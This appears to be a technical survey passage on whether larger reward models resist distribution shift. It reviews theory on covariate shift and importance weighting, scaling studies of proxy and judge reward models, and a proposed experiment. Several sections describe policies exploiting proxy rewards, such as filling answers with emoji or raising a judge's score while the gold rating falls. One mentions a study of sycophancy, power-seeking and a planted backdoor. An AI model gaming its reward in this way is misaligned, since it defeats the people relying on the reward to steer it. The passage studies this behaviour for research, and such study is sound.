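Even a model class that can approximate any function may benefit from weights when data are limited. Gogolashvili and colleagues fitted Gaussian kernels to two functions, with training inputs centred on 0 and test inputs centred on 1.5. Weighting helped for a function that jumps almost vertically from 0 to 1, but the unweighted fit did slightly better for a smooth function. When they used polynomial kernels, weighting clearly helped models limited to straight lines. This fits a 2007 observation by Huang and colleagues, cited by Wen and colleagues, that simpler models tend to gain more from weighting.

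In *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022) assume that the model class contains the true function and that the ratio of target to source density never exceeds $B$. They prove that, with the right penalty, the unweighted fit has close to the lowest possible worst-case error. For one typical class, this error scales as $(B/n)^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $n$ is the number of source samples. The best penalty for that class halves when $B$ increases eightfold. Developers who tune the penalty on held-out source data will therefore tend to penalize too much.

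The same paper shows that a model class only just large enough to contain the true function can do badly under shift. Suppose developers restrict least squares to functions whose norm is no greater than the true function's. The class is well-specified, and without shift this method does as well as the penalized one. Under shift, in some cases its error is at least of order $B^3/n^2$. If $B$ grows in proportion to $n^{2/3}$, the error in those cases does not go to zero, while the penalized fit's error falls roughly as $n^{-2/9}$. The penalized fit succeeds by using functions with a much larger norm than the true one. For any fixed $B$ the lower bound goes to zero, so the classical result still holds. But a policy that developers optimize harder as they collect more data resembles the case where $B$ grows.

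When the density ratio is unbounded but has a finite mean square, Ma and colleagues use weights capped at a level that rises with $n$, and they prove that this method is close to optimal. Weights can therefore be useful for a flexible class even if it contains the truth.

### More parameters than training examples

*Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) gives the most direct argument for larger models. It analyses random-feature models with Gaussian inputs and a linear true function, in the limit where the numbers of examples, input dimensions and features all grow in proportion. A model with few random features can't represent even a linear function exactly, so some of its error comes from misspecification.

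If the shift leaves the overall scale of the inputs unchanged, adding features never increases the bias. When there are more features than examples and no regularization penalty, adding features never increases the variance either, and it does not widen the gap between the errors under an easier and a harder shift. In this regime, the target error is a linear function of the source error. Under a hard shift the slope is at least one, so reducing the source error reduces the target error by at least as much.

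Without a regularization penalty, a growing model's variance rises to a very high peak when the number of features is close to the number of examples, and then falls. Tuning the penalty on the target distribution removes the peak, but tuning it on the source distribution, as developers of reward models would normally do, can leave a peak under a hard shift. In the limit of infinitely many features, the best penalty no longer depends on the shift.

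D'Amour and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion about nearly the same models because they choose the shift differently. Tripuraneni and colleagues choose it independently of the network's random weights, so their result supports using larger reward models when users start asking new kinds of questions, but is much less informative about a policy trained to exploit one reward model.

Large models often fit even the noise in their training labels. In-distribution, this can be harmless ("benign overfitting") if the inputs vary strongly in a few major directions and weakly in very many minor ones, because the noise then spreads thinly over the minor directions. Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, extend the analysis to a shifted target. They assume a correct linear model and take the smallest parameters that fit every label.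 With $k$ major and $m$ minor directions of equal variance within each group, the harm from label noise is, up to a constant,

$$\frac{k}{n}\,r_{\text{major}} + \frac{n}{m}\,r_{\text{minor}},$$

where each $r$ is the target variance in those directions divided by the source variance. With $n = 1{,}000$, $k = 10$ and $m = 100{,}000$, each term is 0.01 if there is no shift. If the target varies a hundred times as much in the minor directions, the second term rises to 1, and the fitted noise does as much damage as the noise in a single label. Ten times as many minor directions would bring it back to 0.1.

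In experiments, blurring test images reduced the error of such models and adding noise increased it. The pattern also held for neural networks with more input dimensions than training examples. But Mallinar and colleagues cite evidence that overfitting is often not benign in practice.

*Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (2024) gives a similar condition for ridge regression. The error shrinks at the same rate as without shift if the overall variance in the minor directions is smaller on the target than on the source, or similar. Optimizing a policy against a reward model may break this condition. In the earlier example, the policy fills its answers with emoji, and emoji use would be a minor direction in the training data.

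### Importance weights in networks that fit every label

In the experiment mentioned earlier, from *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) found that weights lost most of their effect during training. They trained networks for 1,000 passes through the data to tell cats from dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. By the end, models with different weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, and models that differed only in their random seed agreed on 78%. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the first compares majority votes over nine runs, which removes some randomness. Byrd and Lipton saw the same fading when they trained a language model to detect paraphrases.

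The effect of the weights fades because of the logistic loss. Once the network gets an example right by a large margin $m$, the loss is close to $e^{-m}$. Multiplying that loss by 256 has the same effect as reducing the margin by $\log 256$, or 5.5. Since the loss can always fall further, training keeps increasing the margins, and a fixed reduction of 5.5 matters less and less. For linear models, earlier work had proved that the boundary approaches the one with the widest margin, which depends only on where the examples lie. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, formally explain the fading for deep networks. Kimura and Hino add that when training stops after finitely many steps, weights can still matter through the margin and the balance between source and target.

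In the experiments, a penalty on large parameters restored some of the importance weights' effect, and so did batch normalization, which rescales the network's internal signals. Dropout, which randomly switches off units, did not. How much the importance weights count then depends on the strength of a penalty unrelated to the density ratio, which is awkward for anyone who wants the weighting to reflect the correct ratio.

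Byrd and Lipton weighted examples by their label, whereas covariate shift calls for weights based on the input, but their explanation applies to both. If each comparison appears once, with a single winner, a large enough reward model can fit all of them, even where annotators disagree. As with winner-takes-all labels, the gaps between its scores then keep growing during training, so the model no longer matches the Bradley–Terry probabilities and the weights lose their influence. Early stopping partly preserves both the probabilities and the effect of the weights.

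This also makes reweighting less useful as a test for misspecification. If a network already fits every training label, reweighting the examples may not change it, whether or not its model class contains the true reward function.

### Containing the truth and finding it

Ge and colleagues justify studying the well-specified case by claiming that large models are approximately well-specified, but they do not measure whether this is true. The kernel and random-feature results support part of the claim, because greater capacity reduces the bias that shift causes. However, a large shift can amplify any misspecification that remains.

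A more serious difficulty is that their guarantee needs more than a class that contains the truth. It also requires the source Fisher information to have an inverse. In the three-length example without (1, 2) pairs, the Fisher information of the parabola is

$$0.197\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

which has no inverse, so their error rate for maximum likelihood is infinite. A network with more parameters than comparisons usually has many parameter settings that fit the data equally well, and these can disagree about new responses. The size that makes the class plausibly well-specified therefore also makes the conditions of the theorem harder to meet.

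Without coverage, distribution shift can harm even a well-specified reward model, and collecting more comparisons from the original distribution does not reduce the error. The size of the error depends on the training procedure. Reward models start from pretrained language models, and pretraining has the same role as the choice of features in the parabola example. It can favour the right function among those that fit the comparisons, but none of these theorems shows that larger pretrained models do so more reliably.

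## What scaling studies of reward models have measured

Several groups have trained reward models of different sizes, and the larger models usually did better. But besides having a different model class, a larger network has learned more in pretraining and may need fewer preference comparisons to reach the same accuracy. A size comparison is evidence about misspecification only if it rules out these other advantages.

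### Fitted laws for the gold reward

In 2022, Gao and colleagues fitted simple formulas to the gold reward during optimization. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and measure the gold reward from the starting policy's average. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning (RL) then follow

$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

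where each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A higher $\alpha$ means faster early gains, and a higher $\beta$ means that the gains turn into losses sooner. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the reward is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. The RL curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the reward is $\beta d$. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using results up to $N = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $N = 60{,}000$. The RL formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it probably fails close to the starting policy.

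The size comparison varied only the size of the proxy, with the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data unchanged. Under best-of-N, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. Under RL, a single $\alpha$ fitted every size, and only $\beta$ fell as the proxy grew. Small changes in $\beta$ have large effects. With $\alpha = 1$, for example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.30 to 0.25 under RL moves the peak reward from a KL divergence of about 106 to about 403 and raises it from 3.1 to 5.0.

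Gao and colleagues attribute $\beta$ mostly to failures outside the training distribution, such as rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. If they are right, larger proxies suffer less from the shift, as the misspecification account predicts. But every proxy was trained on the same 90,000 comparisons, and larger proxies generally improved faster with more data. Their lower $\beta$ could come from a better model class or from a smaller estimation error.

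They also varied the amount of data, mainly for a proxy with 12 million parameters. More comparisons raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, though less regularly than increasing the proxy's size did. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Larger proxies did not need much less data to pass this threshold, although the researchers mention that some of their other internal findings contradicted this. Extra training steps on the same comparisons helped much less than new comparisons did. Random guessing gives a validation loss of 0.693. The loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes over the same comparisons, and 0.655 after one pass over 8,000.

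Gao and colleagues expected two proxies with the same validation loss to be equally robust to optimization, whether they reached that loss through size or data. The gold rewards at best-of-1,000 weakly supported this. If this is true, a small proxy trained on many comparisons and a large proxy trained on few will fail to about the same degree when their validation losses match. Comparing proxies of different sizes then cannot distinguish misspecification from estimation error, because both raise validation loss and reduce robustness.

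The RL formula also forecasts the effect of iterated RLHF. If developers split the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds with a new proxy in each, and the coefficients stay constant, the final gold reward is $\beta d \log k$ higher than with a single round. New labels on the policy's responses reduce both shift bias and estimation error, so this forecast doesn't favour either account.

The gold-reward setup has limits beyond its fixed labelling rule and winner-takes-all labels. Gao and colleagues excluded two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters because they performed near chance and didn't fit the trend. The gold model and the proxies all use the GPT-3 architecture, and the researchers warn that reward models may resemble each other more than they resemble people. The setup also leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. Most importantly for misspecification,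 even the largest proxy has half as many parameters as the gold model it imitates.

### Forum votes and models of up to 72 billion parameters

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used far more data and much larger networks. They built 15 million comparisons from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, by pairing two answers to the same question and marking the one with more net votes as the winner. They trained Qwen2.5 language models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on these pairs in a single pass. Throughout training, they measured the logistic loss on twelve test sets from other sources.

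| Type of test | What the reward model has to recognize | Loss as training data grew |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (3 sets) | Well-written answers that contain errors, wander off topic or leave something out | Fell as a power law at all three sizes |
| Objective (6 sets) | Correct answers in coding, mathematics, factual knowledge and instruction following | 1.5B: no improvement on any set. 7B: slight improvement on two sets, worse on some harder ones. 72B: fell consistently |
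| Subjective (3 sets) | The preferences of Chatbot Arena users, expert annotators and GPT-4 | Soon levelled off or rose |

The 7B model's results on the harder objective tests look like shift bias. As training data increased, its loss rose on HumanEvalPack, a coding test, and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, while the 72B model's loss fell. More training data should not raise the loss on these tests in a well-specified class.

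Two other explanations are possible. Forum users vote for answers they like, while the objective tests reward correct answers, so the labels follow different rules and this is not pure covariate shift. The model may also have become overconfident, which can raise its loss even if its ranking stays the same. For example, if a model ranks 70% of pairs correctly, its loss is 0.61 when it always scores the higher-ranked answer one point above the other, and 0.95 when the gap is always three points.

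Another result suggests that a large shift in topic can do little harm. Wang and colleagues trained one 7B model on comparisons from all of StackExchange and another only on comparisons from its mathematics site. The two models were 62.8% and 62.9% accurate on Chatbot Arena preferences, and 76.7% and 75.0% accurate on RMB, a broad benchmark for reward models.

### Style and what it leaves unexplained

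Wang and colleagues suspected that differences in style had hidden an improvement on the subjective tests. They described each response by its length and its numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. On each test set, they then fitted a logistic regression that predicts the annotators' choice:

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(u\,D + v \cdot Z\big).$$

Here $D$ is the reward model's score difference between the two responses, $Z$ contains their four differences in style, and $u$ and $v$ are fitted weights. The style terms account for the annotators' preference for length and formatting, so the comparison between reward models depends on the rest of the annotators' judgement.

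Controlling for style barely changed the results on HelpSteer2, the test set with expert annotators, but it substantially changed the results for Chatbot Arena users and for GPT-4. The change grew with model size and training data because the reward models came to rely less on style. Wang and colleagues measured this reliance by correlating whether a response is the longer one with whether the model prefers it, using the phi coefficient, a measure of correlation between two yes-or-no variables. The coefficient tended to fall with size and data, but it stayed above the correlation between length and the forum users' votes.

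Early in training, the model was 82% accurate on pairs where the longer answer had won, but only 57% accurate where the shorter answer had won. The first figure stayed about the same, while the second rose with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A network that could score only length would have had to lose accuracy on one group to gain it on the other, like the straight line in the three-length example. This model improved on the second group without losing accuracy on the first, so it evidently had the capacity to fit both and needed more data to do so.

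With style controlled, the 72B model did better than the 7B model on two of the three subjective tests and slightly worse on the one with GPT-4's labels. But more training data did not lower the loss, which Wang and colleagues call an "open question". Overconfidence can't explain this, because the regression refits the weight $u$ on the scores each time. The researchers suspect that forum users and the test annotators differ in preferences other than style. If so, the labelling rule differs between source and target, and a larger network would learn the forum's rule more accurately without getting closer to the annotators'. The loss also cannot fall below the label entropy.

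Results were similar for best-of-256 sampling from a 7B policy. On Arena Hard, whose AI judge is instructed to value concise answers, the selected responses kept improving until the reward model had been trained on 10 million comparisons. On AlpacaEval, whose judge has no such instructions, the 72B reward model did best after only 0.6 million. The responses it selected became shorter as training continued, which is an advantage only on Arena Hard.

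### The same network with a different starting point

Wang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments come closer to separating the causes, although they were meant to show that forum data are useful. They fine-tuned 72B reward models on three smaller preference datasets, starting from either the ordinary language model or one already trained on forum votes. The table gives accuracy on three tests, with the result of starting from the ordinary model first.

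| Test | HelpSteer2 (7,000 comparisons) | UltraFeedback (100,000) | RLHFlow (800,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (PPE) | 69.9% → 77.2% | 72.8% → 78.2% | 79.4% → 83.0% |
| Code (RM-Bench) | 60.8% → 69.3% | 67.3% → 70.2% | 72.2% → 73.5% |
| Misleading answers (OffsetBias) | 83.1% → 89.8% | 87.3% → 88.1% | 87.9% → 87.5% |

Both starting points have the same architecture and loss, and therefore the same model class, so the differences between them cannot come from misspecification in the formal sense. These differences also shrink as the fine-tuning data grow, as estimation error would. However, the three datasets differ in content as well as size, and the pattern is less regular for the 7B models, whose gains on code were 3.3, 3.7 and 2.4 points. Still, the experiment shows how much pretraining can improve a reward model when the class stays the same. In an ordinary comparison of model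 sizes, such an improvement would look like the benefit of a larger class.

### Judges that write their verdicts

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied generative judges for creative writing, which read two responses and write which one is better instead of scoring each. All their models came from the Qwen3 family. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, with readers' votes as labels, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used the gold judge to label about 21,800 pairs of human-written stories and trained judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on those labels.

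The researchers trained answer-only judges, which give a verdict immediately, to imitate the gold labels. They used reinforcement learning to train thinking judges, which write out their reasoning first. They then used each judge to train a policy with online DPO, which repeatedly samples two new stories from the current policy and raises the probability of the one the judge prefers. Because the judges were trained on human-written stories, their inputs had already shifted at the first step of policy training. The researchers used the gold judge's verdicts on the policies' stories to compute Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison.

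Policies trained with larger judges performed better. In a fit to the average of each run's five best ratings, doubling the size of an answer-only judge was associated with a gain of about 136 Elo, which corresponds to winning 69% of comparisons. For thinking judges, the gain was 116 Elo. The gains continued when the judge was larger than the policy, but they were uneven. For a 4B policy, moving from a 4B to an 8B answer-only judge added 46 Elo, and moving from 8B to 14B added 117. Among thinking judges, the 8B judge did slightly better than the 14B one.

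Thinking judges were more accurate than answer-only judges on held-out human stories at every size. But training with the answer-only judge produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings, and the average advantage across all eight was 107 Elo. Policies trained with thinking judges also fell further from their peak ratings, by an average of 130 Elo, compared with 60 for those trained with answer-only judges. With a 4B thinking judge, the judge's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while the policy's gold rating fell from 803 to 501.

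This counts against a simple version of the misspecification account. A network that writes out its reasoning uses more computation, so it can represent more functions. If a limited model class were the main problem, thinking judges should have had the advantage both before and after the shift. However, the two types of judge also learned by different methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of written reasoning.

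A comparison of checkpoints avoids that problem. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4B thinking judge at several stages of its training and used each version to train a policy. The step-250 version was 79.2% accurate on the fixed test and the step-300 version was 82.3% accurate, but the step-250 version trained the better policy. Both versions are the same network, with the same model class and training method, but training had reached a different function in the class at each step. They resemble the underspecified models of D'Amour and colleagues, whose accuracy on the source was a poor guide to their accuracy after a shift.

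Gao and colleagues' idea that equal validation loss implies roughly equal robustness may hold among proxies that share a training method. But Raychev and colleagues found that across methods, and even across checkpoints, the more accurate judge can be the worse one to optimize against. The two studies also found different effects of policy size. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a 1.2B and a 6B policy. Under a 4B thinking judge, Raychev and colleagues' 8B policy peaked around step 130 and their 4B policy around step 320.

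### Limits of the judge study

Raychev and colleagues ran each setting only once and chose their scaling formula after seeing the data. The formula has separate slopes for the two types of judge, so the figure of 136 Elo is based on eight policies. The gold judge is itself an answer-only Qwen3 model. If fine-tuned judges revert to the original Qwen3 models' preferences on unfamiliar stories, the gold judge and the answer-only judges might agree for that reason, regardless of the quality of the writing. The researchers raise this possibility but did not test it. Policies with high gold ratings could also lack variety. In one setting, 94% of the best answer-only policy's stories began with the same line.

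They also had a second judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, compare the best stories from the two kinds of training. It preferred the answer-only policy's story in 42 of 80 pairs (17 of 40 in the setting with 4B judges and 25 of 40 in the setting with 14B judges). These results don't establish which kind of judge trains better policies. But the gold ratings in the two settings differed by 135 and 269 Elo, which would correspond to about 27 and 33 wins out of 40. The second judge's choices therefore indicate a much smaller advantage than the gold ratings do, if any.

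As in the work of Gao and colleagues, the gold judge is larger than every judge trained to imitate it, and judges of every size are trained on the same amount of data. The gain from each doubling in size could therefore come from a better model class, better pretraining or more efficient use of the 21,800 pairs.

### Scalar models that did not improve with size

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that in two families of publicly released scalar reward models, which output one number per response, the smaller model did better on average across three benchmarks.

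| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 7B | 87.6 | 67.1 | 67.1 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 90.2 | 68.3 | 62.9 |
| Skywork, 8B | 92.5 | 70.1 | 69.3 |
| Skywork, 27B | 93.8 | 67.3 | 60.2 |

The two InternLM2 models are almost tied on average, and the larger one is ahead on two of the three benchmarks. In both families, most of the larger model's losses to the smaller one come from RMB, whose labels come mainly from GPT-4. That fits Wang and colleagues' finding that size helps little with subjective preferences. The Skywork models are built on different language models, Llama 3.1 for the smaller and Gemma 2 for the larger, so they differ in pretraining as well as size.

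Chen and colleagues' own judges, which write out criteria or a solution before their verdict, did improve with size. Versions trained from Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters averaged 73.9%, 77.8% and 81.2% on the three benchmarks. A 32B model trained on the same data to give only its verdict reached 77.4%. Raychev and colleagues' thinking judges also did better on fixed tests like these, but such scores do not show which judge would stay more accurate when a policy is optimized against it.

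### A preregistered study without reward models

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, preregistered measurements of how the effort needed to correct a model grows with its size. The measurements cover attacks on text classifiers, sycophancy, truthfulness, stated dispositions such as power-seeking, and a planted backdoor. Canale discusses reward models only when reviewing earlier work and proposing future experiments, and did not train or measure one. Canale proposes the experiments to find the KL budget or reward model size that keeps the gold reward within a target. The main confound Canale names is that policy and reward model size vary together.

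Running each setting only once can give misleading results about scale. In the first run with a 72B model, correcting sycophancy took much more effort than with the 32B model. Canale added two more runs at 72B, and both met the target after 128 to 256 examples, in line with the smaller sizes, so the apparent change with scale had come from a single random seed.

### What changes when a reward model grows

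None of these studies isolates misspecification, because changing a reward model's size changes its model class, pretrained features and data efficiency together. Any mixture of these changes could explain a benefit of size. A lack of benefit is also ambiguous, because the labels may follow a rule that no network could learn from the source data. Ackermann and colleagues reported gains at different sizes, but their reward models also differed in pretraining.

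The capacity gap between the proxy and gold models in gold-reward experiments adds to the problem. It makes misspecification likely, but the experiments give no way to measure how much of the failure misspecification causes. A small proxy could still be well specified, because the gold model's scores on the relevant responses might follow a simple rule. If larger proxies do better, part of the reason may be that they are more like the gold model.

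Developers could vary the model class alone by starting from one pretrained network and restricting how many parameters they train. They could do this with low-rank adapters, for instance, which add small trainable matrices to a frozen network. Raising the rank enlarges the class while pretraining stays the same. Wang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments instead changed the starting point and kept the class fixed. If reward models became more robust at higher ranks even with plentiful preference comparisons, that would be better evidence of misspecification than an ordinary comparison of model sizes.

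### An experiment that would separate the causes

For each size of reward model, researchers could train one model on comparisons of the starting policy's responses, another on comparisons of an optimized policy's responses, and a third on an equal mixture. They would test all three on held-out comparisons from the optimized policy. Repeating this with larger and larger datasets would give three learning curves per size, to each of which they could fit a formula such as

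$$L(n) = L_\infty + A\,n^{-\gamma}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of comparisons, $L_\infty$ is the loss the curve approaches with unlimited data, and $A$ and $\gamma$ describe how quickly it approaches that loss. The difference between the source and target values of $L_\infty$ estimates the shift bias. The three-length example shows which patterns to expect. The numbers are avoidable losses on the target with unlimited data.

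| Case | Source only | Equal mixture | Target only | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parabola, both kinds of pair in the source | 0 | 0 | 0 | Only estimation error |
| Parabola, no (1, 2) pairs in the source | 0.91 | 0 | 0 | Missing coverage |
| Straight line, both kinds of pair in the source | 0.328 | 0.111 | 0.041 | Misspecification |

If a source-trained model never catches up, the cause could be missing coverage or misspecification. Training on the mixture helps distinguish the two, because only a misspecified class has to trade accuracy on one distribution for accuracy on the other. Wu and Choudhury's experiments on translations and essays used these three kinds of training set but did not include the learning curves or an optimized policy.

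Repeating the experiment with networks of different sizes would then distinguish two possible benefits of size. If the gap between the mixture-trained model and the target-only model narrows as the networks grow, larger reward models are less misspecified in the way that matters for the shift. If the three curves approach the same loss at every size, and larger networks just need fewer comparisons to reach it, the benefit is data efficiency.

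A gold model with the same architecture as the proxy would serve as a control, because the class then contains the true reward by construction. Any remaining gap must come from missing coverage, imperfect training or bad extrapolation. Using a larger gold model would show how much the capacity gap adds. Researchers should draw the labels at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities so that the label entropy is known exactly. Subtracting this entropy from the target-only model's $L_\infty$ gives the approximation error. Human comparisons would be more realistic, but a gap that persists at every size could then come from the preference model as well as the network.

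Testing proxy reward models of every size on the same optimized responses keeps the comparison fair, but responses that exploit one proxy's errors may be easy for another to score correctly. Researchers would therefore also need to test each proxy on responses from a policy optimized against that proxy.

Extrapolating the learning curves is the weakest step. Aouad and colleagues come closest to the proposed design, with learning curves at three proxy sizes, but all their training comparisons came from the starting policy. A source curve can also look flat at first if the responses that matter are so rare in the source that the loss falls only much later. Wang and colleagues saw a sudden drop in the 72B model's training loss after about 12.6 million comparisons, which a smooth curve fitted to the earlier data would have missed.

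The experiment would also need repeated runs. Canale calculates that estimating a power-law exponent to within 0.1 from five sizes spanning a hundredfold range requires measuring the quantity at each size to within about 11%. Combining five model sizes, three kinds of training set, five dataset sizes and three random seeds would require 225 reward models for each gold model.
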